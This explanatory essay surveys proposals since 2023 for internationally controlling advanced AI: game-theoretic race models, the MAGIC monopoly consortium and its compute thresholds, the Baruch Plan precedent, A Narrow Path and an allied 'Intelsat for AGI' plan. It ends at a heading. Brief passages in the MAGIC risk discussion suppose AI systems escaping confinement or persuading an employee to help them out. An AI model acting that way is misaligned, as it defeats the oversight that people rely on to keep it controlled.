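# Proposals since 2023 for an AI monopoly consortium, deterrence by sabotage, and treaties that limit AI training

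## The cooperation problems and the institutions proposed in 2023

Proposals for the international control of advanced AI set out who may build the most capable systems, within what limits, and what happens to a state that ignores those limits. They grew out of a worry about competition between governments, which see AI as a source of economic and military strength. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to let its developers skip precautions, even if it believes the technology could do great harm to everyone, itself included.

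*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though authors draw the line in different places. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all such tasks. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It matters to governance because large training runs need many specialised chips, which outsiders can track more easily than ideas.

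### Why states that want a limit may still race

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems, so the design should follow from the problem. An *enforcement problem* exists when each party gains by breaking an agreement while the others keep it. In a *distribution problem*, the parties want an agreement but disagree about who gains how much from it, as when Canada and the United States divide a salmon catch whose size both know. Bargaining becomes more complicated when many states are involved, when their weight is very unequal, or when they are uncertain about what other states are doing, what other states want, or how the world works.

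Writers on AI also rely heavily on two other cooperation problems. In an *assurance problem*, each party would keep the agreement if it were confident that the others would. In a *commitment problem*, a party cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage that it will hold later. Koremenos and colleagues have no separate heading for either. Assurance problems fit mostly under their headings for uncertainty about other states' wishes and conduct. Commitment problems are harder to place, since they can arise even when nobody is hiding anything.

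A small example shows how these problems differ. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race towards superintelligence. The payoffs are symmetric, so the table gives only one state's.

| This state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

The outcome depends on the payoff to racing alone. If that payoff is 4, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an enforcement problem.

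If racing alone brings only 2, the best reply to restraint is restraint. A state that expects the other to restrain with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 3*p* from restraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so restraint pays once *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this assurance problem a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The threshold rises quickly with the payoff for racing alone. With a payoff of 2.5, *p* must exceed two thirds. With 2.9, it must exceed about 91%, so an assurance problem can be nearly as hard to solve as an enforcement problem.

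States in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if the game repeats. Suppose two states face the choice every year, and each responds to a breach by racing permanently. A state that cheats gets 4 points once and then 1 a year, while a state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year. A state therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values next year's points at a third or more of this year's. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by how much weight states must give to the future before cooperation holds. If racing alone yields 10 points instead of 4, the required weight rises to about 78%.

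The remedy is weaker in a race to superintelligence. The state that gets there first may be able to stop its rival from ever responding, so it would have no future retaliation to fear. Koremenos and colleagues explicitly set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. A race that one side can win outright may well be such a crisis.

The same numbers can illustrate the other two problems. Suppose there are two possible treaties, one worth 4 to state A and 2 to state B, the other worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Both states prefer either treaty to a race, but they may haggle over which one to sign until the race has started. For the commitment problem, suppose that A is ahead and offers to share enough of its gains to raise B's payoff from 0 to 2 if B stands aside. B would prefer this to the 1 it gets from a mutual race. But B races because it foresees that nothing will oblige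 A to share its gains once A has won.

### The dispute over which problem the AI race presents

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which is a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce a bargain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that they are in a trust dilemma, which has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The decision matrix in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the trust dilemma. It ranks mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then a mutual race, and restraining alone last, the same order as 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example above.

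The disagreement depends on how much a state fears the AI it is racing to build. If racing alone scores 4, as in one version of the table, and any racing brings a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both states with −*D* points, then racing alone is worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15*D*. This falls below 3 once *D* is greater than about 2.7, so even a fairly small disaster turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. Against a state that is racing anyway, however, restraint is worth −0.15*D* and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*D*, so racing is the better choice for any *D*. Fear alone therefore does not make a state stop first, at least if a second racer adds no danger, but it lowers the trust that a state needs to restrain itself. With *D* at 10, a state restrains itself if it thinks the other is more than about 44% likely to do so. With *D* at 100, the threshold is below 6%.

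*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 15% in a fuller model. Each of two states either races or pauses, where pausing means maximum safety but slower development. The right choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better off the winner is than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the value of winning safely. If both states rate a catastrophe as bad enough, both pause. If both rate its severity low, both race, and mutual racing dominates when the two are nearly level. Between these extremes, a mutual pause can hold if the states trust each other. The model also has an outcome in which the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

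The symmetrical table doesn't include that lopsided case, which makes a treaty harder to draft because only one of the parties needs policing. The model may also understate what a leader would give up under a treaty. A leader that pauses can still come first if its lead is large, but a treaty that halts the work would remove that chance. The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited.

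A single label may be too coarse for "the AI race". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test set of AI safety scenarios built from classic games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and brinkmanship with Chicken, a game in which each side hopes the other will swerve. It pairs standard-setting with coordination games, in which the parties want to match each other and have little reason to cheat. An agreement on superintelligence could face several of these problems at once.

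Different cooperation problems call for different institutions. Koremenos and colleagues expect a severe enforcement problem to produce a smaller membership, more authority for a central body, and links to other issues, so that a state that cheats also loses something on those issues. They expect a severe distribution problem to produce a larger membership and more linked issues, since both give negotiators more to trade. They expect uncertainty about behaviour to lead to a central body that collects information. They give reasons for these conjectures but do not formally derive them. If the conjectures are right, a treaty on superintelligence faces a conflict over membership from the start, because the enforcement problem favours a small membership and the distribution problem favours a large one.

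One of their requirements applies to every design: sanctions hold an institution together only if the members who must impose them have a reason to do so. A treaty can provide for punishment, but that provision has little force if the members imposing it would lose more than the offender.

### Four models for international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) identified eight functions that international bodies might serve in governing AI and grouped them into four institutional models. Eleven researchers wrote the paper, including several at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Duncan Snidal, a co-author of the 2001 article on rational design.

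The proposed Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. This would be difficult because there was little science to agree on. The IPCC's most recent assessment at the time drew on 14,000 papers, and nothing comparable existed on advanced AI. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps check compliance. States could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, as they refuse flights from countries not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

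A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them, much as Gavi finances vaccines for poor countries, but it could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing power for technical safety work, as the European laboratory CERN does for particle physics, but it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier AI.

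Ho and colleagues then rated each function against four objectives:

| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Collaborative |
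| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Governance Organization |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Governance Organization |

Only the column on geopolitical risk concerns a race between states. It has two unqualified yeses, for monitoring compliance and for controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. Ho and colleagues list no existing international effort for monitoring. For inputs, they list only the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Those controls are a tool in the rivalry, and China never agreed to them.

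Ho and colleagues call high-stakes agreements on AI development by states, such as arms control treaties, "the more distant case", and give them only one paragraph. They correctly note that states may stay out for fear that others will cheat in secret, and may also fear that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary. Because advanced AI relies on large amounts of computing power, big projects could be easier to track, and automated monitoring might protect some secrets. Yet negotiations over verification, the measures by which parties check that others keep an agreement, are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ho and colleagues add in a footnote that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides will be "highly difficult", although major powers might share an interest in safe systems.

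Ho and colleagues speculate that a neutral coalition such as the Collaborative, with strong technology of its own, could also calm the race, because a state that fell behind would have less to lose. Access to that technology could also reward states that accept restrictions. They cite the Atomic Development Authority, a body proposed after the Second World War, as one precedent. It would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, whereas other AI projects could continue alongside the Collaborative.

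### Seven models in a wider survey

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by function.

| Model | Usual precedents | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | The Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, G20 | A forum that issues non-binding standards |
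| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization, civil aviation | A body that certifies national regulators, with trade barriers against the uncertified |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency, arms control treaties | An agency that approves large training runs |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board to keep AI from upsetting geopolitical stability |
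| International joint research | CERN, the Human Genome Project | A shared laboratory, in some versions with a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the nuclear fuel bank | The Frontier AI Collaborative |

The mechanisms in the enforcement chapter go far beyond safety standards and include bans and moratoria, non-proliferation regimes, export controls, verification, licences and registers of key materials. Maas and Villalobos describe such proposals as particularly widespread, and some are drastic. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a global watchdog with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build AGI. Nindler proposed an enforcement agency that the UN Security Council could back with force in extreme cases. The campaign group PauseAI was already proposing a compute threshold above which new training runs would need approval from an international agency.

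The chapter also cites objections from Drexel and Depp, who expected states to find such intense oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate, even if it worked technically. Others objected that the nuclear precedent developed slowly. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took its leading role against proliferation with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997, forty years after its founding.

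In their chapter on joint research, Maas and Villalobos note that some projects would combine research with enforcement to create an international monopoly. Their precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority. Dewey had suggested a similar AI project but admitted that it might be politically intractable. The chapter also covers Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would include a global moratorium on AI above a compute threshold.

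The nuclear precedent for a monopoly is discouraging. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. According to one account she summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. In the terms used above, this was a distribution problem, and arguably a commitment problem too, because the Soviet Union would have had to trust an arrangement in which the United States started with the bomb.

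### How much the typologies of 2023 left out

Of the two classifications, the one by Ho and colleagues covers shared science, standards and access but mostly misses the race between states. It includes the relevant functions, but none of its four models is built around stopping a rival from developing superintelligence, and it leaves arms control for later.

The claim is wrong about Maas and Villalobos for two of the three later kinds of design. Their joint-research model covers an international monopoly, and their enforcement model covers bans and training-run approvals. They leave aside treaties that create no institution of their own, though their suggestions for further research mention Dewey's convention to ban or strictly regulate certain AI development, and a proposed convention under which states would never develop AGI or superintelligence weapons.

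Maas and Villalobos conclude from their survey that most proposals were vague and did not work out the attributes an institution would need. They also report significant gaps in research on treaty design, including how reciprocity affects the parties' behavior and who would settle disputes. These questions concern enforcement and assurance, and a proposal can belong to the right category without answering them.

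Neither classification includes deterrence, in which states keep each other in check by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. The stabilisation model of Maas and Villalobos comes closest, with early warning, crisis coordination and measures to build trust, but it is meant to prevent conflict rather than threaten it. The omission is reasonable because a survey of institutions covers bodies that states set up by agreement, and rivals can deter each other without agreeing to anything. Koremenos and colleagues exclude tacit bargains from their definition of an institution, however important such bargains may be. Hatz likewise discusses deterrence by sabotage under security strategy and puts international institutions and agreements in a separate category.

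The later work therefore developed two ideas recorded in the surveys and added a third. MAGIC, published in autumn 2023, would give one world consortium the sole right to build AI above a set limit. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance. Draft treaties that would cap or halt AI training began with a proposed compute cap in autumn 2023. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, drafted a much more detailed agreement.

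## A world consortium with the sole right to build frontier AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a short paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a consortium whose member states would jointly support its laboratory, share what it produced and ban comparable work everywhere else. Narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans or detect fraud, would be unaffected, and companies could still build general models below a size limit.

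### Why a single developer

Many proposals of the time relied on audits of finished systems. Hausenloy and colleagues think such audits come too late, because a model might quickly gain dangerous abilities during training. They point out that governments regulate most global hazards, including biological weapons, without waiting for someone to create them. To intervene earlier, overseers would have to monitor training constantly and be able to stop it at signs of danger. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that this requires one central facility and an immediate moratorium on advanced development outside it.

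The last step doesn't quite follow, because inspectors with the power to halt a training run could work in five laboratories as well as in one. A better argument for a monopoly appears later in the paper, in its discussion of the "safety tax", the speed or ability that a developer gives up for a safer design. Internet access and more computing power make a system more capable and easier to sell. Developers who compete will therefore tend to favour unsafe systems, even with inspectors in the building, while a developer without competitors can accept a slower or less capable design.

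MAGIC targets the race between states. If each state must choose between restraint and racing, a working monopoly removes the option to race. It would also ease the commitment problem because, as long as no member or faction controlled the laboratory, no member could reach superintelligence first and then keep the gains.

All of this holds only once the states have joined. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility. They offer only a rough path, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development impose national moratoria, which then become the basis for a treaty and for MAGIC. The countries that stop first would face the original assurance problem, because they would have to trust the others to follow.

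Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, perhaps after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety norms in this way. MAGIC would need a crisis severe enough to frighten governments but mild enough to survive. This would be an uncomfortable route, because the argument for MAGIC rests on disasters that might leave nobody able to learn from them.

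### How the moratorium would work

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two compute thresholds. Training runs that reach the lower "Frontier Threshold" would come under mandatory national oversight, with closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. States would by default prohibit runs that reach the higher "Horizon Threshold". The paper suggests requiring members to block runs of 10^24 FLOP or more, based on the compute that frontier models used in 2023. It gives no figure for the lower threshold.

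This is a strict limit. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of that year, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A training run might use 40% of that capacity, so a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit, so the moratorium would have stopped companies from training another model with that much compute. The agreement MIRI drafted in November 2025, outlined in its *Summary* (2026), prohibits training above the same limit, which developers had far exceeded by then.

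Enforcement would start with cloud providers. Each member would order those on its territory to block training runs above the limit, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues believe this requires no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. That seems optimistic, because Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so the provider and the customer can be the same company. A customer could also try to split a run between several providers, none of which would see the total.

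The second layer of enforcement is the hardware. In 2023 most commercial buyers anywhere could purchase AI chips, and nobody tracked where the chips went. MAGIC's members would monitor the chip supply, for example through a directory, and use export controls against states that stayed out or broke the rules. The paper cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Inspectors could plausibly watch 30 organisations, but the authors expect access to widen as investment grows and chips become cheaper and more powerful.

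They also admit that compute may become a weaker proxy for how capable a model is, since algorithmic progress lets developers do more with fewer operations. To compensate, they propose lowering the threshold over time. Each reduction would outlaw work that had been legal and bring more people under the ban, so the monopoly would have to expand to keep covering the same capabilities.

### The order of work inside the laboratory

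MAGIC's mandate would be to build powerful models as safely as possible, with speed a lesser concern. It would first experiment with the largest models of the day, at about the level of GPT-4, and try to design equally capable models that are "provably safe". It would slowly expand what its models could do only if this worked. If it could not show that a model was safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

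The reason for revisiting earlier work is that nobody understands the internal computations of current models well, and some of their abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used them. Hausenloy and colleagues mention two alternatives. "Cognitive emulations" would imitate human-like reasoning in steps whose limits an engineer could predict. An "open agency" design would separate a system's model of the world from the parts that plan and act. Both were more ideas than products in 2023, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that substantial evidence for safer architectures is lacking. They add that such systems cannot compete with ordinary ones that have more computing power, so they want the moratorium first.

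Even successful safety work could be dangerous. If the laboratory found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller opaque model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far stronger. Research would therefore need vetting before the laboratory shared it, even with scientists in member countries.

For security, the laboratory would keep sensitive systems off the internet and divide its staff into compartments. Scientists would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison for disclosing secrets, and be barred from similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

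They recognise that secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, which probably advances faster when many groups try different approaches. They would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction, even though this would somewhat weaken security and control. This stretches the meaning of "single developer" considerably. The laboratories would have their own directors and reputations and might compete, though without the commercial pressure companies face.

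Membership would be open to every country. The consortium would first build narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and sharing their results with one more member would cost little or nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, and the members would have to share the profits from them fairly. The paper calls for a mechanism to do this but does not design one, so the members would be negotiating how to divide the profits when the sums were largest.

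Open membership also conflicts with security, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. They propose that many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would give up building frontier AI in exchange for products from a laboratory they could not enter. Hausenloy and colleagues think that economic benefits and greater safety would still be reason enough to join. This is plausible for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, since it gives up very little, but much less obvious for China or the United States.

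The proposal's preferred precedent for such an agreement, the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, supports it only partly. Industry could replace those gases with others that did the same job. Under MAGIC, states would have to give up a technology before anyone had found a safe substitute.

### Whether the consortium should be exempt

Some people who favour a limit on training compute reject the exemption for MAGIC. They argue that the limit is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether in an international body, a company or an army. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly harmless, states will want to cross it for their own projects. If it is high enough that crossing it might be fatal, the consortium should not cross it either. They also object on political grounds that people who might accept a limit on everyone will resent one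 that exempts a privileged laboratory.

At 10^24 FLOP, the first half of this dilemma is the main problem for MAGIC. Developers had already passed that limit without catastrophe, so a government could reasonably ask why its own scientists should stay below it. The paper's answer would be that a limit needs a safety margin, particularly when better methods keep getting more capability from each operation. The second half of the dilemma starts to matter when the laboratory moves beyond existing capability.

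The best reply is that MAGIC would have to take small steps from a level that people had already survived, and halt like everyone else if nobody could show that the next step was safe. Its exemption would then cover only the experiments needed to find out whether safe systems are possible.

A second part of the reply is that a consortium would make fewer attempts. Suppose that each training run beyond the limit carries an independent 1% chance of disaster. One consortium that makes five such runs takes a total risk of about 5%. If Heim's 30 actors make five runs each, the total is about 78%. The benefit of a monopoly depends on those assumptions, however. At a 50% risk per run, five runs bring disaster with a probability of 97%, so a monopoly would barely reduce the risk. A monopoly would also help little if the danger lies in a flaw that all developers share, because the first run beyond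 a certain point would then be as dangerous as the thirtieth. A ban without exceptions would avoid even the 5% risk, if it held.

The reply also depends on someone being able to tell in time that a step is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge this or what would count as proof. The omission is serious because they open by arguing that abilities can appear suddenly during training. If so, a test of the last model is only limited evidence about the next one, inside MAGIC as well as outside it. Taking small steps and being ready to abort reduce the danger but do not remove it.

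The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, addresses the objection by adding another limit. Under its suggested tiers, only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI. No one, including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. This version of the exemption is the most worth defending because the laboratory would at least know in advance that its privilege had a limit. Somebody would still have to assign each system to a tier before it was built.

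### What could go wrong with one laboratory

A monopoly would put much that is worth stealing in one place. If the moratorium works, everyone outside falls behind, and a copy of the consortium's best model becomes more valuable each year. The states with the strongest motive to steal it would include members, whose citizens would work there. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large secrets can be kept, since about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak and its nature stayed hidden from the public until near the end of the war. But the consortium would mainly need to keep its secrets from rival governments, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union during the project.

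Accidents are a related worry. In *The Narrow Path*, the futurist Wood (2024) answers questions about a later plan by Miotti and others, and notes that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks. He thinks some AIs might find psychological or physical ways out of any confinement, so he would forbid certain experiments altogether. An air gap, which physically separates a computer from outside networks, does not stop an employee from helping a system that has persuaded them to do so.

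Having only one laboratory would also make errors of judgement harder to catch. With several developers, a rival may notice a fault that the first has missed, or repeat an experiment and get a different result. Nobody outside MAGIC would have a comparable model on which to repeat experiments, and compartments would keep many of the people inside from seeing the whole project. The small network of laboratories would help, but each extra site would be another target for thieves.

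Members could also put pressure on the rule to stop, because they would have given up their own projects and would be paying for this one. The rule is easy to accept at the start, when members lose nothing by stopping. After ten years without a general-purpose system, finance ministries might ask what they were paying for, and a government with a struggling economy might want the next model released early. MAGIC's narrow scientific products would relieve some of this pressure, but less than the paper implies, because narrow AI would remain legal outside the consortium. Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaFold without any treaty. The benefits that only MAGIC could provide would come from its general systems, which the rule might hold back.

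MAGIC's directors would fear losing members, much as a company that cuts corners fears its competitors. If a large member left and restarted its own programme, the others would be back in the original race, possibly with the laboratory's former staff on both sides.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have considered a monopoly of this kind once before. In early 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control it. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March.

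The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run all the dangerous plants. Nations would keep the safer work, such as research with small reactors. The consultants rejected a system in which nations ran their own nuclear plants and promised to let inspectors in, because much of the work towards a power station is also work towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions behind lawful activities.

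A monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise. If only one authority may enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Similarly, under MAGIC, inspectors who found a very large training run outside the consortium would not need to establish what it was for.

The two designs differ on location. The report proposed spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alarmed and would still have plants of their own. MAGIC would preferably put everything in one neutral country. A small host would be unlikely to win a race by seizing the facilities, but it might also be unable to keep a great power out.

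Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use a veto to escape it. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, an essay that recommends the plan as a model for AI, describes a governing body of 11 states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and six elected ones, all without a veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

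Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, with the veto intact. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

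One participant in Wood's discussion blamed the veto for the failure, which is procedurally correct but leaves out why the Soviet Union objected. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and later it would have faced a governing body with a majority of American allies. Gromyko's timetable put the risk of going first on the United States, which would have had to disarm before anyone could check that others were not arming. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945, and better drafting probably would not have changed his mind.

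MAGIC would divide the risk differently from the Baruch Plan, which would have let the United States keep its advantage for years. American companies led the field in 2023, so an immediate moratorium would have set the United States back most at the beginning. That might make the offer more credible to the Chinese government but harder for the American government to accept. American firms would still have some of their lead if the arrangement collapsed, because they would keep their existing models, chips and experienced staff.

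### *A Narrow Path* and later designs

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, with Miotti as its lead author. The plan keeps the aim of international control but changes the order in which states would build it. In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they would create international institutions strong enough to survive rogue projects and rivalry between states. Phase 2 would develop the science for "transformative AI under human control", including ways to measure intelligence and engineer systems that are safe by design.

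The 2023 paper proposed the ban and the laboratory together. *A Narrow Path* puts the prohibition first and adds a joint laboratory, called GUARD, later, in Phase 1. It also relies less on compute alone. Its safety conditions would rule out AIs that improve other AIs, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. These conditions address a weakness that Hausenloy and colleagues had admitted, but they are harder to check than a count of operations.

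The new sequence partly addresses the objection to an exemption, since the 20-year prohibition on superintelligence applies to everyone. It also lets states agree on a ban before they argue about who should own a laboratory. But it removes one of the incentives to join MAGIC, because countries would give up the technology well before the joint project had anything to share.

The plan is also more specific about governance. Its Phase 1 board would resemble the Security Council, with major states as permanent members holding vetoes, which Baruch had tried to exclude. According to Wood, when a webinar participant objected, Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust replied that states could agree on a treaty with vetoes much sooner than on one without them. He suggested an initial treaty good enough for Phase 0 and a stronger one in Baruch's style for the long term. The great powers would then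 have to surrender their vetoes after the first treaty had already given them most of what they wanted.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) cites MAGIC as a forerunner and proposes placing computing power under an international organisation with a few secure facilities. Member states would keep the ability to halt the central body. This safeguard against concentrated power, which the 2023 MAGIC paper lacks, borrows from the theory of deterrence by sabotage.

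In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan without a monopoly. It calls for a deal between all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Developers could check one another's results, and there would be no single target for theft. But inspectors would have to hold back several competitors at once, each with a reason to move slightly faster than the rest.

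## A consortium limited to allied states

Some proposals replace MAGIC's worldwide membership with a smaller group of countries that already trust one another. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most concrete version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that set up the first global network of communications satellites. He expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, and Forethought published the paper as unfinished work from a line of research it doesn't plan to continue.

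MacAskill defines AGI more strictly than most authors, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. His project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

### Members, equity and votes

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" states, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because their companies are essential to making advanced chips. The plan excludes Taiwan, home of the leading chip manufacturer TSMC, to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories.

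Members contribute money, goods or services and receive equity, which entitles them to a share of the profits.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

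Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. A two-thirds vote is required for major decisions, including which company develops the AI, what values it is trained to follow, when to deploy it, and any change to the treaty. The nine founders together hold 67%, only a third of a percentage point more than they need, so if all later members voted against a proposal, a single founder with an average share could block it.

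This protection has a gap because company shares carry no votes and nobody can vote with unsold shares. Until someone bought part of the 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points issued, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone. The main proposal closes the gap by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in its appendix omits this rule, although it may be the allies' most important protection.

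### The ban, the companies and the later joiners

As summarized, the plan bans all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty allows some. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's, and the project could change it as methods improved.

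A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), explains the exception. MacAskill wants to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. This might win over companies and weaken the incentive to race. He is unsure whether it is technically possible to restrict abilities this selectively. His doubt is reasonable, because a model that is excellent at programming and mathematics already has many of the skills of an AI researcher.

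The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its systems, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out. Unlike MAGIC, which would start with a moratorium and move slowly, this consortium would speed up first to gain a lead, so that it could proceed more cautiously later. MacAskill would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more power to stop and start its development, but this is worthwhile only if the members do slow down once they are ahead.

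Other governments could buy equity and join later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. The draft invites China and the European Union, but existing members could reject any applicant by a two-thirds vote. Countries that stay out would remain "in good standing" if they avoid large unauthorised training runs and do not attack members. They would receive some of the profits, paid access to certain models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off non-members that are not in good standing from AI-related trade.

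These terms would give China little influence. With about 17% of the world's population, it would receive roughly 0.9% of the equity for being in good standing. Even if it bought all of the 23% available to later members, it would hold about 24%, less than the third it would need to block a major decision.

### How Intelsat worked and changed

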